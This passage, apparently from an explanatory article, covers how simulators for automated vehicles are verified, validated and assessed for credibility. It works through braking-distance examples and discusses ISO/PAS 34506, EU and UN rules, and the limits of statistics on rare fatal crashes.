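Verification then checks whether the program solves its own equations correctly, which needs no real car. For a car braking from 15 m/s at 7 m/s², the exact braking distance is 16.1 metres. A simple program that updates the speed ten times a second, and assumes it stays constant between updates, overestimates the distance by about 0.75 metres. With a hundred updates a second, the error shrinks to about 7.5 centimetres. If shortening the time step still changes the answer noticeably, the step is too long.

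Validation compares the simulator with physical tests. A program can pass verification perfectly and fail here, because it may be solving the wrong equations.

The last step is to judge whether the simulator is credible for its intended use, given the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the team knows only that the car's deceleration lies between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s². With a half-second delay before braking, the stopping distance from 15 m/s could be from 22.5 to 24.8 metres. The team should report that range, since a single figure would imply more precision than the simulator has.

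The UN rules cover similar topics, and the industry finds them too detailed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects especially to documenting the qualifications of individual staff, and says assessors should look at the simulator's results instead. But assessors can check results only where they have something to compare them with. For crashes that nobody can stage, much of the evidence for trusting the simulator is how carefully it was developed.

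### A braking test with an agreed tolerance

Suppose a manufacturer and an approval authority agree that simulated stopping distances must be within 5% of those on the track. The real car takes 0.5 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s², like the car on the dry road at the start. The simulator wrongly uses a delay of 0.6 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s².

At 15 m/s, the simulated car stops in 23.06 metres. In ten track runs, the real car stops in 23.57 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. At 95% confidence, the simulated distance is between about 0.1 and 0.9 metres too short. The tolerance is 1.18 metres, so the simulator passes.

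With only three track runs and the same average and spread, the simulated distance could be anywhere from 2 metres too short to 1 metre too long, so the team could not show that the error was within the tolerance. A conventional test would detect a difference with ten runs but not with three, and Wu objects to such tests for this reason.

The table compares the two cars at three speeds, leaving out the variation between runs.

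| Speed (m/s) | Real stopping distance (m) | Simulated stopping distance (m) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.14 | 12.25 | +0.9% |
| 15 | 23.57 | 23.06 | −2.2% |
| 30 | 79.29 | 74.25 | −6.4% |

If the team tests only at 10 and 15 m/s, the simulator looks very accurate, but at 30 m/s its error exceeds the tolerance. At that speed, with an obstacle 75 metres ahead, the simulated car stops just in time, while the real one hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s (about 28 km/h).

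The simulator does well at low speeds because its two errors nearly cancel out. The overlong delay adds distance in proportion to speed, and the overly strong brakes remove distance in proportion to the square of speed, so the braking error matters more at higher speeds. Measuring the delay and the deceleration separately would have exposed both errors at any speed. The tracer experiments behind the diabetes simulator had the same advantage over measuring blood glucose alone.

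A simulator that passes the test is also not reliable in every verdict. If the simulated car stops half a metre short of a pedestrian, the real car could hit the pedestrian even when the simulator's error is well within the tolerance. Testers should treat such a result as undecided and repeat the scenario on the track.

### What the ISO specification adds

The EU annex and the UN rules don't specify how assessors should carry out these checks, so different authorities could reach different verdicts on the same simulator. ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026, offers a common method. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO, the international standards body, can issue with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs.

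Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes the standard's three levels of assessment: how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The third level is easy to neglect, but even a simulator that models braking accurately becomes misleading if someone uses it to test whether the car recognises pedestrians.

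The specification covers both open-loop and closed-loop simulation, according to ISO (2026). In an open-loop test, the driving software receives a fixed sequence of inputs, such as recorded camera images, regardless of what it decides. In a closed-loop test, its decisions affect the inputs that follow. A simulator can be accurate in open-loop tests but wrong in closed-loop ones, because a small error changes the situation the car faces next. An ISO summary of the draft also mentions hybrid set-ups, in which part of the hardware or the whole vehicle is real.

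The specification does not cover validating individual models, such as models of sensors or of the car's motion. Somebody still has to do that work. In the braking example, an assessor who looked only at stopping distances from low speeds could qualify the simulator without learning that the delay and the brakes were both wrong. Highways News reports that the specification can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's own requirements.

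Newer simulators make this harder, because a learned world model like Waymo's may have no separate brake or sensor model for an assessor to test. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British driving-software company that contributed to the specification, hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods. Japan has raised a similar concern about cars in which a single AI model does all the driving. In October 2026 it proposed that the UN group examine whether such cars need their own requirements.

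### Crashes that nobody can stage

Testers could easily find the error at 30 m/s by braking hard from that speed on an empty track. They can't run the same check with a real pedestrian, so they have to assume that a simulator that is accurate for dummies, lower speeds and near misses is also accurate for fatal collisions.

How far that assumption is justified depends on what the simulator has to predict. Engineers understand braking well enough to extend a validated model to a somewhat higher speed. They have much less basis to predict how a frightened person will move, or how a camera system will interpret the image of a body lying partly under a car. A single credibility verdict for the whole simulator can hide this difference, so the stated limits of use may be the most important part of the assessment.

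The European Union has been appropriately cautious. Since 2022 it has limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year, and the 2026 amendment prepares to lift that limit for automated parking first. Parking systems may not exceed 30 km/h, so testers can check them at full speed on real ramps and corners. The tests still depend partly on the manufacturer, which specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A test with that object in the car's path cannot show how the system would respond to a smaller one, although the authority may ask for additional scenarios, and a separate test uses objects that are hard for the sensors to detect.

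Regulators combine simulation with track tests, which can expose errors in the simulator, and road driving, which can expose situations missing from the scenarios. They also expect to learn from the cars after release. This approach is reasonable for common failures but much weaker for rare ones.

The EU regulation suggests, as one possible criterion, no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to demonstrate this, which would take a hundred cars 34 years running day and night. Before release, it therefore has to rely on simulation and argument, with reports from the road coming later. If 1,500 cars each drove 12 hours a day for a year, the criterion would allow about 0.7 deaths. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would be about 6.6 deaths, and the authorities would probably notice.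 If it were only twice as high, there would be about 1.3, and one year of reports would be too little to distinguish that from 0.7.

Milder events give an earlier warning. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes recorded in everyday driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where guessing gives 0.5. Measuring that distance is therefore useful for spotting risky behaviour in a fleet, but the result does not show that a fleet which keeps its distance will have fewer deaths of every kind. Reports also need to include the miles driven, as Consumer Reports points out, because a crash count means little without them.

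Much of the practical detail is still to come. The forum may adopt a guidance document for assessors in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), and its experts are planning further work on credibility and testing. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Britain and the European Commission have proposed using Regulation No. 185 as a basis for letting manufacturers choose virtual tests instead of physical ones under other UN vehicle rules. That would save money, but dropping physical tests would give manufacturers fewer chances to discover errors in their simulators.
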